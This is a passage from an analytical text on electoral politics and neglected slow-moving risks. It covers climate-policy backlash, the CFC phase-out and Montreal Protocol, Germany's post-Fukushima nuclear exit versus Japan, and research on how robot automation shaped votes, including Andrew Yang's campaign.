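Canada's Conservatives made "axe the tax" their slogan. In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, scrapped the consumer carbon charge and then called an election, which the Liberals won in April. Donald Trump's threats against Canada dominated that campaign, so the repeal may have only removed a weakness. The Liberals kept the charge on large industrial emitters, whose costs voters do not see when they buy fuel.

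As part of Germany's governing coalition, the Greens promoted a 2023 law requiring new heating systems to run mostly on renewable energy. Their opponents portrayed it as a minister coming for people's boilers. In the February 2025 election, which was about migration and a weak economy, the Greens fell to 11.6% of the vote and the far-right AfD, which opposes most climate policy, doubled its share to 20.8%. The heating law can account for only some of that, because inflation and immigration also helped the AfD. In Britain, the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, a law they had voted for in opposition and strengthened in government.

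Attacking climate policy does not guarantee electoral success, however. Australia's conservatives went into the May 2025 election with a plan to build nuclear plants in place of much of Labor's renewable energy, and Labor won 94 of the 150 seats. The Liberals still dropped their net zero emissions target that November.

Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes how Trump's second administration quickly reversed much of US policy on clean technology and emissions. Congress repealed a large part of the Inflation Reduction Act in 2025. Most of the act's investment had gone to Republican-leaning areas, and some Republican politicians quietly worked to save parts of it, according to Burgess. They did not defend it as climate policy, which may be why only part of the act survived. According to an official Democratic review of the 2024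 defeat, messages about climate and green energy had made workers in traditional industries anxious about their jobs. Burgess accepts this but argues that climate change as a whole still hurt Republicans more.

Public opinion has not followed policy. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and the gap between the parties has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that the Pew Research Center has asked the question. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 65% of registered voters supported moving to entirely clean energy by 2050 and 77% opposed ordering federal agencies to stop research on global warming. Two-thirds thought global warming was already raising the cost of living. But 78% were worried about the price of petrol, and Democrats have mostly campaigned on prices. In early July 2026, the political scientist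 Zeitzoff observed that there was "almost no serious discussion of climate policy, even from Democrats".

### What keeps the issue secondary

The idea that voters do not reward prevention explains more about climate politics than it did about floods. A levee protects the town that paid for it. If the United States eliminated its emissions, about seven-eighths of the world's would continue, and most of the benefit would go to people who cannot vote in American elections. Even a well-informed voter would not see the results of a successful policy by the next election, but would notice the turbine and the car ban. The Spanish miners rewarded the compensation more than the prevention.

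Events have affected how much politicians talk about climate change. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that attention to the subject rose and fell with news stories and outside events. Events have had much less effect on votes, as the German floods show, or on laws. The largest American climate law passed in 2022, without any disaster that year comparable to Hurricane Katrina. Solar panels and batteries had become cheap enough to subsidise, and the party behind the law had stopped quarrelling about it. This counts against the claim that attention needs a sudden event, but is consistent with the need for a workable remedy.

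If party avoidance were the main cause of neglect, climate change should have mattered more to voters once one party took a distinct position. It did among that party's supporters. In the 2020 campaign, the issue ranked near the top for Biden's voters and low for Trump's, according to Pew Research Center's *How important is climate change to voters in the 2020 election?* (2020). A party with a clear position gives voters a choice, but it can't make them base their vote on it. Avoidance explains the silence of 2012 and part of the quiet of 2026, when Democrats were the party associated with the issue but judged that another subject would win more votes.

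Organised interests have worked differently here than in Crenson's steel town, where U.S. Steel hardly had to speak to keep pollution off the agenda. According to Egan and Mullin, fossil fuel and related industries worked with the conservative movement for decades to spread the case against regulation, which hardened Republican resistance to both climate science and climate policy. These interests helped make climate change a fight between the parties. In a system with as many vetoes as the American one, that has a similar effect on legislation to keeping the subject off the agenda. During the 2024 campaign, Trump reportedly told oil executives that he would scrap Biden's policies if they raised $1 billion for him.

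It is hard to say how much of the resistance the companies created. Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on carbon, so their representatives would have had reason to oppose a cap on emissions even without lobbying. Merkley and Stecula's results also suggest that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic politicians. Crenson's method calls for comparing places that face the same danger but have different industries, and this comparison gives some support to both explanations, company influence and voters' own interests. Australian coal seats turned against Labor while rich Sydney suburbs elected climate independents, but the coal seats contained miners as well as mining companies. Texas, which has the strongest oil industry in the country, built more wind and solar power in 2021 than any other state, although its politicians had not taken up climate change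 at all.

The closest parallel to Gary's silence is among Democrats. Harris supported a ban on fracking in 2019, when she was competing for Democratic votes across the country. In the September 2024 debate, when the moderator asked why her position had changed, she replied "let's talk about fracking because we're here in Pennsylvania" and promised not to ban it. No company needed to threaten her, because she knew how many electoral votes Pennsylvania had and how close the race there would be.

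## Ozone depletion and nuclear power: two risks that brought action

Disaster preparedness, pandemics and climate change have all been neglected to some degree, but studying only neglected risks cannot reveal what causes neglect. Even if voters rank every neglected risk low, that may not be the cause, because they may have ranked the risks that governments dealt with low too. Crenson needed to compare Gary with East Chicago for the same reason.

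Governments took drastic action against ozone depletion and, in Germany, against nuclear power. Elections had almost nothing to do with the action on ozone. In Germany, a regional election two weeks after the Fukushima accident mattered a good deal, but Japanese voters later elected the party most supportive of nuclear power.

### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that industry adopted around 1930 as safe refrigerants. They do not burn or poison anyone, and they hardly react with anything, so manufacturers also used them in foam, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in *Nature* what this stability implied. Nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light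 breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The common CFCs last between fifty and a hundred years, so the damage would keep growing long after production stopped. In 1974 nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

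Ozone depletion was a slow-moving technology risk with an invisible harm, yet the United States acted within four years. Many shoppers stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped them from its products. Federal agencies announced plans for a ban in late 1976, under the Republican Gerald Ford, and issued the final rules in 1978, under the Democrat Jimmy Carter. Neither man had made ozone depletion an issue in the 1976 campaign, and the change of party did not interrupt the rulemaking.

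Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and the gas in them was easy to replace. Butane and similar propellants cost less, and pump sprays needed no propellant at all. Shoppers worried about ozone could switch brands without giving anything up, but to vote on the issue they would have had to put it ahead of inflation.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. Chemists knew of compounds that might work, but expected them to cost several times as much. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses in 1980, producers and users of CFCs formed a lobby to fight the proposal, and the Reagan administration did not pursue it. Scientists had also lowered their estimates of the eventual damage, which made delay easier to defend. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes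 because nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

Spray cans and refrigerators make a useful comparison because the danger, the country and the voters were the same. The government acted on spray cans, where a cheap replacement was available, but stalled on refrigerators, where there was none.

### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Satellite pictures of the "hole" soon followed.

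Historians of the treaty disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, played down its influence because delegates knew that scientists had not yet established its cause. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it changed the mood in which delegates judged the evidence, and made caution seem reasonable. Both could be right, since the hole may have influenced delegates who did not cite it in their arguments. It was an unusual focusing event because it appeared over Antarctica, which has no permanent residents, and left no victims to demand action.

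In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten extra years. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Later amendments replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out, which rich countries largely completed in 1996. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

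Voters had little to do with this. The main American fight took place inside the Reagan administration, where some officials opposed strict limits. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty, and the ridicule helped the officials who wanted strict limits. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0. Because no party opposed it, ozone could not decide anyone's vote, however much a voter cared about it.

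### Why the producers gave way

Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, so the government could control the whole supply by regulating those firms. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company resisted controls for a decade, then said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. By then an environmental group had gone to court to make the EPA act. American firms faced the prospect of rules that would not apply to their European competitors, so an international treaty suited them better. The British and French governments, whose chemical companies were less prepared for the change, resisted longer.

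In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone had also thinned over populated northern latitudes, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Some accounts attribute the decision to a sense of responsibility and others to profit, since the company stood to sell the more expensive replacements. The order of events suggests that DuPont was responding to regulation, because it had shelved its research on replacements when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned.

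The replacement for CFCs in refrigerators was not quite ready in 1987. Chemists had a short list of compounds and a rough idea of the cost, and the Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to finish the work. Having likely substitutes and a rough cost is easier than having a proven remedy, but it is still a demanding condition. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2165 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. By contrast, a country that cuts its carbon emissions alone keeps only a small share of the benefit.

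Some of the replacements, known as HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too, again by dealing with a fairly small number of producers.

### Fukushima and an election in Germany

The chance of a serious nuclear accident and the stock of nuclear waste both build up over time, with no set date for the harm. In West Germany, opposition to nuclear power produced a political party, the Greens. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, protesters had already forced the government of Baden-Württemberg to give up a planned plant at Wyhl in the 1970s. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 then lifted the new group's vote in that year's European election. The Greens won 3.2%, enough to earn public money, which they used to build a national organisation.

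Two decades later the Greens were in government with the Social Democrats, and the coalition agreed with the power companies to close Germany's reactors by about 2021. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP) reversed that decision and let the reactors run longer. Stefan Mappus, the Christian Democratic premier of Baden-Württemberg, was one of the loudest advocates of the reversal.

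On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was due to vote on 27 March. On 14 March Chancellor Merkel put a three-month hold on the extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered a safety review. Germany's seven oldest reactors shut down, and an eighth was already out of service.

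The Greens won 24.2% of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, up from 11.7% five years earlier, and the Social Democrats won 23.1%. Together they had 71 of the 138 seats, one more than they needed for a majority. The Christian Democrats lost a state they had governed for 58 years, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

The federal government did not go back to its old policy after the election. While engineers reviewed reactor safety, an ethics commission considered the future of nuclear energy. At the end of June, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

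### How many votes the accident moved

In *Green governments*, Potrafke and Wüthrich (2020) use opinion polls to reconstruct the campaign. A poll taken between 10 and 12 March put the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats ahead of the Greens and Social Democrats by 48% to 43%. The last two polls before the vote put the Greens and Social Democrats ahead by the same margin, 48% to 43%, and they finished ahead by 47.3% to 44.3%.

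The lead therefore moved by eight points in about two weeks. If the accident caused even a little over three of those points, the government would have stayed ahead without it. The shift is uncertain because it is measured from one poll with a margin of error of several points, and two of that poll's three days fell on or after the day of the accident. Polls had also shown the opposition ahead in January. Mappus blamed the accident for his defeat, SBS reported, but he had reason to prefer that explanation. The Martens Centre's *Regional elections in Germany* drew the same conclusion from the narrow result, though the think tank belongs to the Christian Democrats' European party family.

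Most of the Greens' rise, however, came before the accident. They had won 11.7% at the previous election and were polling at 19% in late February and 21% in the poll that overlapped with the disaster, so the polls already showed between three-fifths and three-quarters of their eventual gain. Gabriel and Kornelius (2011), in *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, warn against attributing the result to Fukushima alone. The state was bitterly divided over Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild the capital's railway station underground, and police had used water cannon on protesters. Mappus was also one of only two German premiers in more than thirty years whom voters rated negatively just before a state election.

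Even so, the accident changed what the campaign was about. Gabriel and Kornelius report that when people were asked an open question about the state's most important problems and could name up to two, 41% named nuclear power, 29% the station and 6% the environment and climate. The most common answer was thus a danger from reactors that had not failed.

Other researchers followed the same people over time, which avoids the risk that two polls reached different sorts of voter. Faas et al. (2012), in *Die Vermessung der Dynamik*, were already running an online panel in Baden-Württemberg when the accident occurred. Afterwards, 47.9% of their respondents gave a more anti-nuclear answer than before, 36.8% gave the same one, and about 15% moved the other way. People on the right moved most. The results cover opinions on reactors and do not show how many respondents changed their vote.

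*Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) used a German household survey that interviews the same people every year. About half the 2011 interviews took place before the Fukushima accident and half after, so the study compared the two groups, allowing for the usual differences between people interviewed early and late in a year. Concern about the environment rose by about a fifth, and in one version of the analysis the share of people who sympathised with the Greens rose by 1.7 percentage points. The published version, *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (2015), adds that Green support also rose in Switzerland and Britain, but only among people who lived near reactors.

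A modest national gain of 1.7 points could still have been enough in Baden-Württemberg, where a switch of 1.5% of voters would have erased the three-point gap between the two sides. Baden-Württemberg's premier seems to have mattered as well. In neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted the same day, the Greens won 15.4%, according to AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011), but the Christian Democrats, who were in opposition there, also gained votes.

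### What Merkel's reversal did

Merkel's change of policy did not save Mappus, who had to drop a position he had defended more loudly than almost anyone. Gabriel and Kornelius found that 67% of people in the state saw his reversal as an election manoeuvre. The federal economics minister had reportedly told industry representatives that the suspension was largely an election manoeuvre too, which did not help.

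Nationally, by contrast, Merkel's change of policy appears to have saved her party votes. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, placed voters and parties on a scale from −5, for closing all reactors at once, to +5, for building more. Supporters of the Christian Democrats averaged about +1.5 in the summer of 2010 and −1.3 days after the accident, the largest shift of any party's supporters. Meyer and Schoen estimated that between 9% and 14% of them would have left, mostly for parties on the left, if they had still seen the party where they saw it in 2010.

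In May, about 12% of the opposition parties' supporters found the government's reversal believable, compared with 60% of Christian Democratic supporters, so it kept votes without winning new ones. The estimate rests on small groups, with only 92 Christian Democratic supporters in the March survey. It also leaves out the campaign the Greens would have run against a government still defending its reactors, so the loss without the reversal might have been larger.

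Once the main parties agreed on nuclear power, the issue gave voters little reason to choose between them. In the 2013 federal election, the Greens won 8.4% of the vote and Merkel's party won 41.5%. The Greens' tax plans were among the other things that hurt them that year, but they had also got what they wanted on their best issue.

### Japan votes

Opinion moved against nuclear power in Japan too. In a Pew survey in the spring of 2012, 70% of Japanese wanted their country to rely on it less, up from 44% a year earlier. Tens of thousands of people joined weekly protests outside the prime minister's residence. In September the governing Democratic Party adopted the goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s.

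In December 2012 Japan's Liberal Democratic Party won 294 of the 480 seats in the lower house. It had governed for most of the period when the country built its reactors, and was the large party least hostile to them. During the campaign it promised only to decide within three years whether idle reactors should restart. It won four of the five districts in Fukushima prefecture.

This was hardly a vote for nuclear power. The Liberal Democrats won 27.6% of the party-list vote, barely more than in 2009, when they lost heavily. They won the election because the Democrats collapsed after three years of broken promises and a sales tax rise, while several smaller parties split the remaining vote. Turnout was the lowest since the war. The campaign was mainly about the economy, and the Liberal Democrats' position on nuclear power was vague enough to give opponents little to attack.

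Voters who wanted to punish the industry also had no obvious party to vote for. As recently as 2010 the Democrats had planned to build at least fourteen more reactors by 2030. The Tomorrow Party, which campaigned for an end to nuclear power within ten years, was less than three weeks old on election day. It won 5.7% of the list vote and nine seats, about a third of what a fully proportional system would have given it.

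### What Germany had that Japan lacked

Germany had a party that had been identified with the issue for thirty years, had governed at national level and was large enough to take power in a state. Voters therefore did not need to learn its position in two weeks. Germany also had an earlier phase-out plan with dates for closing the reactors, so Merkel could revive a policy that officials and companies had worked through. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was already available when the policy window opened.

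Issue ownership alone is not enough to win votes. Japan's small Social Democratic Party had opposed nuclear power for decades but won 2.4% of the vote in 2012. A party also needs to be big enough for people to think voting for it is worthwhile, and Germany's voting system had allowed the Greens to grow to that size. Japan elects most of its lower house in single-member districts, which put small parties at a disadvantage.

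Timing is the main rival explanation. Baden-Württemberg voted 16 days after the Fukushima accident and Japan 21 months after it. But only a month after the accident, Tokyo re-elected Governor Shintaro Ishihara, an open supporter of nuclear power. That suggests an election soon after a disaster is not enough, although mourning subdued the campaign and Ishihara was a famous incumbent.

Fear of losing votes may also explain less of the German decision than it seems to. Merkel said an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk, and she went through with the phase-out after her party lost the state election. Meyer and Schoen say they cannot determine her motives from their data. The Swiss government decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors, although the accident had gained the Greens little support there outside the areas near the plants. But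 Switzerland had no earlier law with closing dates to revive, and it did not set any dates.

Industry had less power to block action than Crenson's account of Gary might suggest. The German power companies lobbied hard for the 2010 extension and got it, but it was reversed within months. They later received about €2.4 billion in compensation.

Japan used less nuclear power than Germany for several years, though no election brought this about. Reactors closed for routine inspections and stayed closed because local governors withheld consent to restart them and a new regulator imposed stricter rules. In 2014 Japanese reactors produced no electricity.

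### Action that may have done harm

Germany's nuclear phase-out has many more critics today than ozone policy does. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the output of German power plants after 2011 with what they predicted the plants would have produced had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap left by the closed reactors. They estimated the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and judged that the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents could not plausibly be as large.

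German wind and solar power grew by more than the lost nuclear output, as defenders of the phase-out point out, but it could have replaced coal instead. A better defence is that the European Union caps total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations, so cuts elsewhere may have offset the extra emissions from German coal. However, the cap does not limit the soot that coal plants emit.

Putting the Greens in charge of Baden-Württemberg also made no obvious difference to its emissions. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared the state with a weighted mix of other German states that had followed a similar path before 2011. They found no sign that the new government had reduced carbon dioxide emissions or raised the overall use of renewable energy by 2015, and wind power's share was lower than in the comparison mix. Some Green supporters objected to turbines because they harm birds and landscapes.

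Germany's phase-out law outlasted the alarm that had produced it. The country closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a national poll that month, 59% of Germans said that closing them was a mistake.

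## Automation and factory jobs in election campaigns

After Fukushima, German voters could see the danger of nuclear power and could vote for a party that had opposed it for thirty years. With automation, the replacement of human labour by machines, voters have had neither a visible danger nor a party with a long record of opposing it. Automation probably still changed how some people voted, though the candidates in those elections hardly discussed it.

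In a 2017 Pew survey, 72% of Americans feared a future in which computers and robots could do more human jobs, and 58% wanted limits on how many jobs firms could hand to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Yet when the 2016 American National Election Study asked people to name the country's most important problem, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate that year to acknowledge the challenge of automation, and her campaign website referred to it six times in the whole election cycle. Donald Trump promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which had gone to machines, but Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) observe in *Political machinery* that he barely mentioned technology.

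Unlike most slow-moving technology risks, automation has already harmed people, many of them in particular towns and trades. They may still find it hard to see that automation was the cause. A mill that moves abroad makes the news, but one that automates may stay open and stop replacing workers who retire, so the people who lose out are often school-leavers it would otherwise have hired.

### Robots and the 2016 election

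Frey and colleagues asked whether Trump improved most on Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate of 2012, in places where industry had recently installed robots. They had no count of the robots in each place, so they estimated exposure from national figures for each industry:

Exposure of an area = Σᵢ (share of the area's jobs in industry i in 2011) × (national rise in robots per thousand workers in industry i, 2011 to 2015)

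As an invented example, suppose carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. An area with 10% of its jobs in car plants would score 2, and one with 1% would score 0.2.

They calculated exposure for 722 local labour markets and compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties. Before adjustments, each extra point of exposure was associated with a 2.0 percentage point larger swing to Trump. Adjusting for unemployment, education, age, race, dependence on manufacturing and competition from Chinese imports reduced this to 1.2, and comparing only counties in the same state reduced it to 0.5.

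Recent local troubles might still have influenced both robot adoption and voting. Frey and colleagues therefore predicted each area's exposure from its industries in 1980, which raised the within-state estimate to 1.3, the figure they prefer. That estimate implies a gap of about 0.9 points between a county three-quarters of the way up the exposure scale and one a quarter of the way up. By comparison, the average county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans.

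They then used the 1.3 estimate to recalculate the election result with fewer robots. The table shows Trump's margin over Clinton as a percentage of the vote. He needed 270 electoral votes to win.

| Increase in robot exposure | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Trump's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 306 |
| 10% smaller | −0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 290 |
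| 75% smaller | −2.92 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 280 |
| 95% smaller | −3.75 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 260 |

The popular version of this result, that robots elected Trump, depends on Pennsylvania. Clinton would have won the state only if the number of robots had barely grown, and then by fewer than a thousand votes out of about six million. The estimated effect of 1.3 has a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 2.1. If the true effect were below about 1.2, Trump would have won Pennsylvania and the presidency even if industry had added no robots. With the lower estimate of 0.5, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton. The Michigan result is much more robust because Trump's lead there was tiny and the state has many car plants.

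As a second check, Frey and colleagues tried to predict American exposure from the spread of robots in ten European countries, but with all the controls in place the European data hardly predicted it. The estimate was 6.8, with a margin of error that included zero.

Researchers also disagree about whether robots or imports did the damage. Axios' *China blamed for destroying U.S. manufacturing* (2018) reported on economists who emphasised Chinese competition, and Frey answered that robots still had a significant effect after he controlled for it. The harder problem is that places with heavy industry in 1980 have other things in common, such as shrunken unions and young people who moved away. County results also cannot show that the people who switched to Trump were the ones who had lost out to machines.

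### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, got closer to individual voters. They used surveys of how people had voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's present job is a poor guide to their exposure, because someone who would once have built cars may now be waiting tables, and waiting tables is hard to automate. So they asked what job each person would probably have had before the robots came:

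Exposure of a person = [Σⱼ (probability of working in occupation j) × (how easily machines can do occupation j)] × (pace of robot adoption in that country and year)

The probabilities come from the jobs that people of the same age, sex and education used to hold in the same region. In an invented example, a man would have had a 40% chance of an assembly job that scores 0.9 for automatability and a 60% chance of service work that scores 0.3. His overall score is 0.54. A graduate with a 10% chance of the assembly job and a 90% chance of an office job that scores 0.2 gets 0.27. The gap widens if robots spread quickly in their country.

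Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, reports that people three-quarters of the way up the scale of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people a quarter of the way up. Average support for the radical right in the sample was only about 5%. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* cites another figure from the researchers' article, an increase of 2.8 points on a base of 4.8%, and adds that automation also raised support for the left, by about a third as much.

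The estimate depends on how well the formula isolates the effect of robots. Age, sex and education predict radical-right voting for many reasons besides automation, so the estimate has to come from how their effect varies with local industry and the pace of robot adoption. If robots spread fastest in the countries and years in which a radical-right party was getting established anyway, the method could attribute to robots support that the party won by its own efforts. Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. In an interview with Dolan (2022), *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig called a worker's vulnerability "tricky to assess" and said that nobody should read the study as making economic distress the only or the main cause of the radical right's rise.

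Schöll and Kurer (2023), in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, studied 324 West German counties and found that those with more robots and more investment in information technology shifted towards socially progressive parties, while the centre-right and the authoritarian right lost vote share. Factory jobs declined in these counties, but service and professional jobs grew by more, and people who train for such work tend to hold progressive views. Most of the change came as routine workers retired and their successors took different jobs.

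This is compatible with Anelli and colleagues' result. A machinist in Stuttgart may turn to the far right while two young engineers move in next door and vote Green. It does undermine the idea that areas with more robots become more populist, and it suggests that the effect on votes depends on whether other work appears. In the United States, other work often did not appear. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in an area there reduced employment by about six jobs. Schöll and Kurer also mention research suggesting that firms without robots fall behind and shed workers anyway, which is a problem for any estimate that assumes a factory would have survived unchanged without robots.

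### Who gets the blame

In a 2014 survey, 35% of out-of-work Americans of prime working age said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they were not working, slightly more than the 32% who said jobs going overseas. But Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that as of 2018 the loss of factory jobs was blamed mainly on trade in public debate.

In two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, Mutz varied what people believed had caused a job loss. Those who blamed trade felt worse about the loss, supported international trade less, and had more faith that tariffs could bring factory jobs back. Even a single job lost to trade could make people see a threat to the nation and make white Americans more inclined to think their country superior to others. People reacted less strongly in all these ways when they heard that a machine had taken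 the job.

Survey evidence from 2016 suggests that the blame had shifted. In the election study mentioned above, workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after accounting for education, party, nationalism and the amount of import competition in their industry. The pattern held among people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little competition from imports. But a server in a town that lost its factory to Mexico may have good reason to dislike trade, and a single survey cannot show that fear of automation came first.

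Blaming trade for lost factory jobs is more accurate for some periods than others. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from China accounted for about a tenth of the factory jobs lost in the 2000s, or nearly a fifth counting the knock-on effects. Most of the loss had other causes, and automation was only one of them. Trade was a real but minor cause that received most of the attention.

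Politicians can campaign against a foreign country more easily than against a machine. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring is politically potent because an identifiable group of outsiders gains from it, while no comparable group gains from automation. Politicians can also offer an obvious remedy for job losses from trade, such as a tariff or a wall, whereas someone who wants fewer robots has to explain why firms should work less efficiently than their competitors. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on technology would be a bad thing.

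Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) add that limits on imports unite nationalist voters, while limits on automation divide them. A party that depends on those voters therefore has reason to steer debate away from automation, as any party does when an issue divides its supporters. They also note that the argument over causes is odd, since a better safety net would help laid-off workers whether their jobs went to robots or foreign factories.

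People can also direct this resentment at immigrants. *We Were the Robots* (2019), the working-paper version of Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's study, describes an experiment in which people had to choose whom a company should lay off. They picked more immigrants when the reason was new machinery than when it was restructuring. The paper also suggests why the left gained so little: voters had stopped believing promises of compensation, the main parties had converged on economic policy, and the unions that once tied factory workers to the left had shrunk.

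Politicians could blame employers for automation, since employers decide to buy the machines. Unions were best placed to make this argument, but they often accepted new equipment because they expected plants without it to close. A few politicians have tried to hold employers responsible. Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed in September 2019 that companies pay five years of payroll tax for each job they eliminated through automation. He left the presidential race two weeks later with around 1% support. The radical right has not taken up the cause with newer technology either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) finds that radical-right members of parliament side with those who want AI adopted.

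Voter turnout fell in American counties that were more exposed to robots. Import competition reduced incomes by about as much but did not reduce turnout. A survey experiment traced the difference to beliefs about whether the government could do anything about each problem. If that is right, the lack of an easy fix discourages people harmed by automation from voting and politicians from talking about it.

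### Telling people about automation

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether correcting misinformation would change the minds of workers who blame trade for job losses. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people who saw evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs went on opposing trade and immigration. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research institute at Harvard, reported that they also did not become more willing to support policies that would prepare workers for new technology.

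Zhang's result seems to conflict with Mutz's, since both researchers changed what people heard about the causes of job loss but only Mutz saw opinions change. The reason may be that Mutz asked people to react to a story about a particular worker losing a job, which is much easier than revising a settled view of immigration because of a general forecast about robots, as Zhang asked people to do. Campaigns mostly tell stories, so their messages are closer to the one Mutz tested.

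An average effect of zero may also hide opposite changes in different people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. Most had seen it as a major threat to employment overall, although only a quarter worried about their own prospects. The information calmed them, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. A campaign that simply informed voters might therefore create as many new opponents of a policy as new supporters.

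Newer technology has produced a clearer shift in opinion. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom used text-generating AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they became more favourable to progressive social policy. Technology can therefore change people's policy views without making them fear for their own jobs, contrary to what researchers had tended to assume. The study is small, and it measured opinions straight after people had used the tool, so it is unknown whether the shift would last until an election.

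Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both what participants said and whether they signed petitions. They found limited knowledge of AI and automation, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. Indifference is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lack of political conflict. People want action, much as they did on flood prevention, but no one has given them a way to vote for it.

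### Andrew Yang's campaign

In November 2017, Andrew Yang, a businessman who had run a charity that placed graduates in start-ups, entered the race for the US Democratic presidential nomination and campaigned on automation. He said that Trump was president because "we automated away four million manufacturing jobs" in the swing states, and that truck drivers, cashiers and call-centre workers would lose their jobs next.

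The figure was wrong as he gave it. American factories employed about 17.3 million people in 2000 and 12.8 million in 2019, so four million is roughly the national loss from all causes. The best-known support for blaming machines came from Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University, who attributed 88% of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to rising productivity. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, showed why the 88% figure is misleading. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so the computer industry made American manufacturing appear to produce far more with fewer people. Without that industry, output had barely grown, as one would expect if factories were losing business to imports.

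Yang's remedy was a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. He proposed to fund it partly with a 10% value-added tax, and people on some existing benefits would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend. Paying about 235 million adults would have cost some $2.8 trillion a year before any savings, when the whole federal budget was $4.4 trillion.

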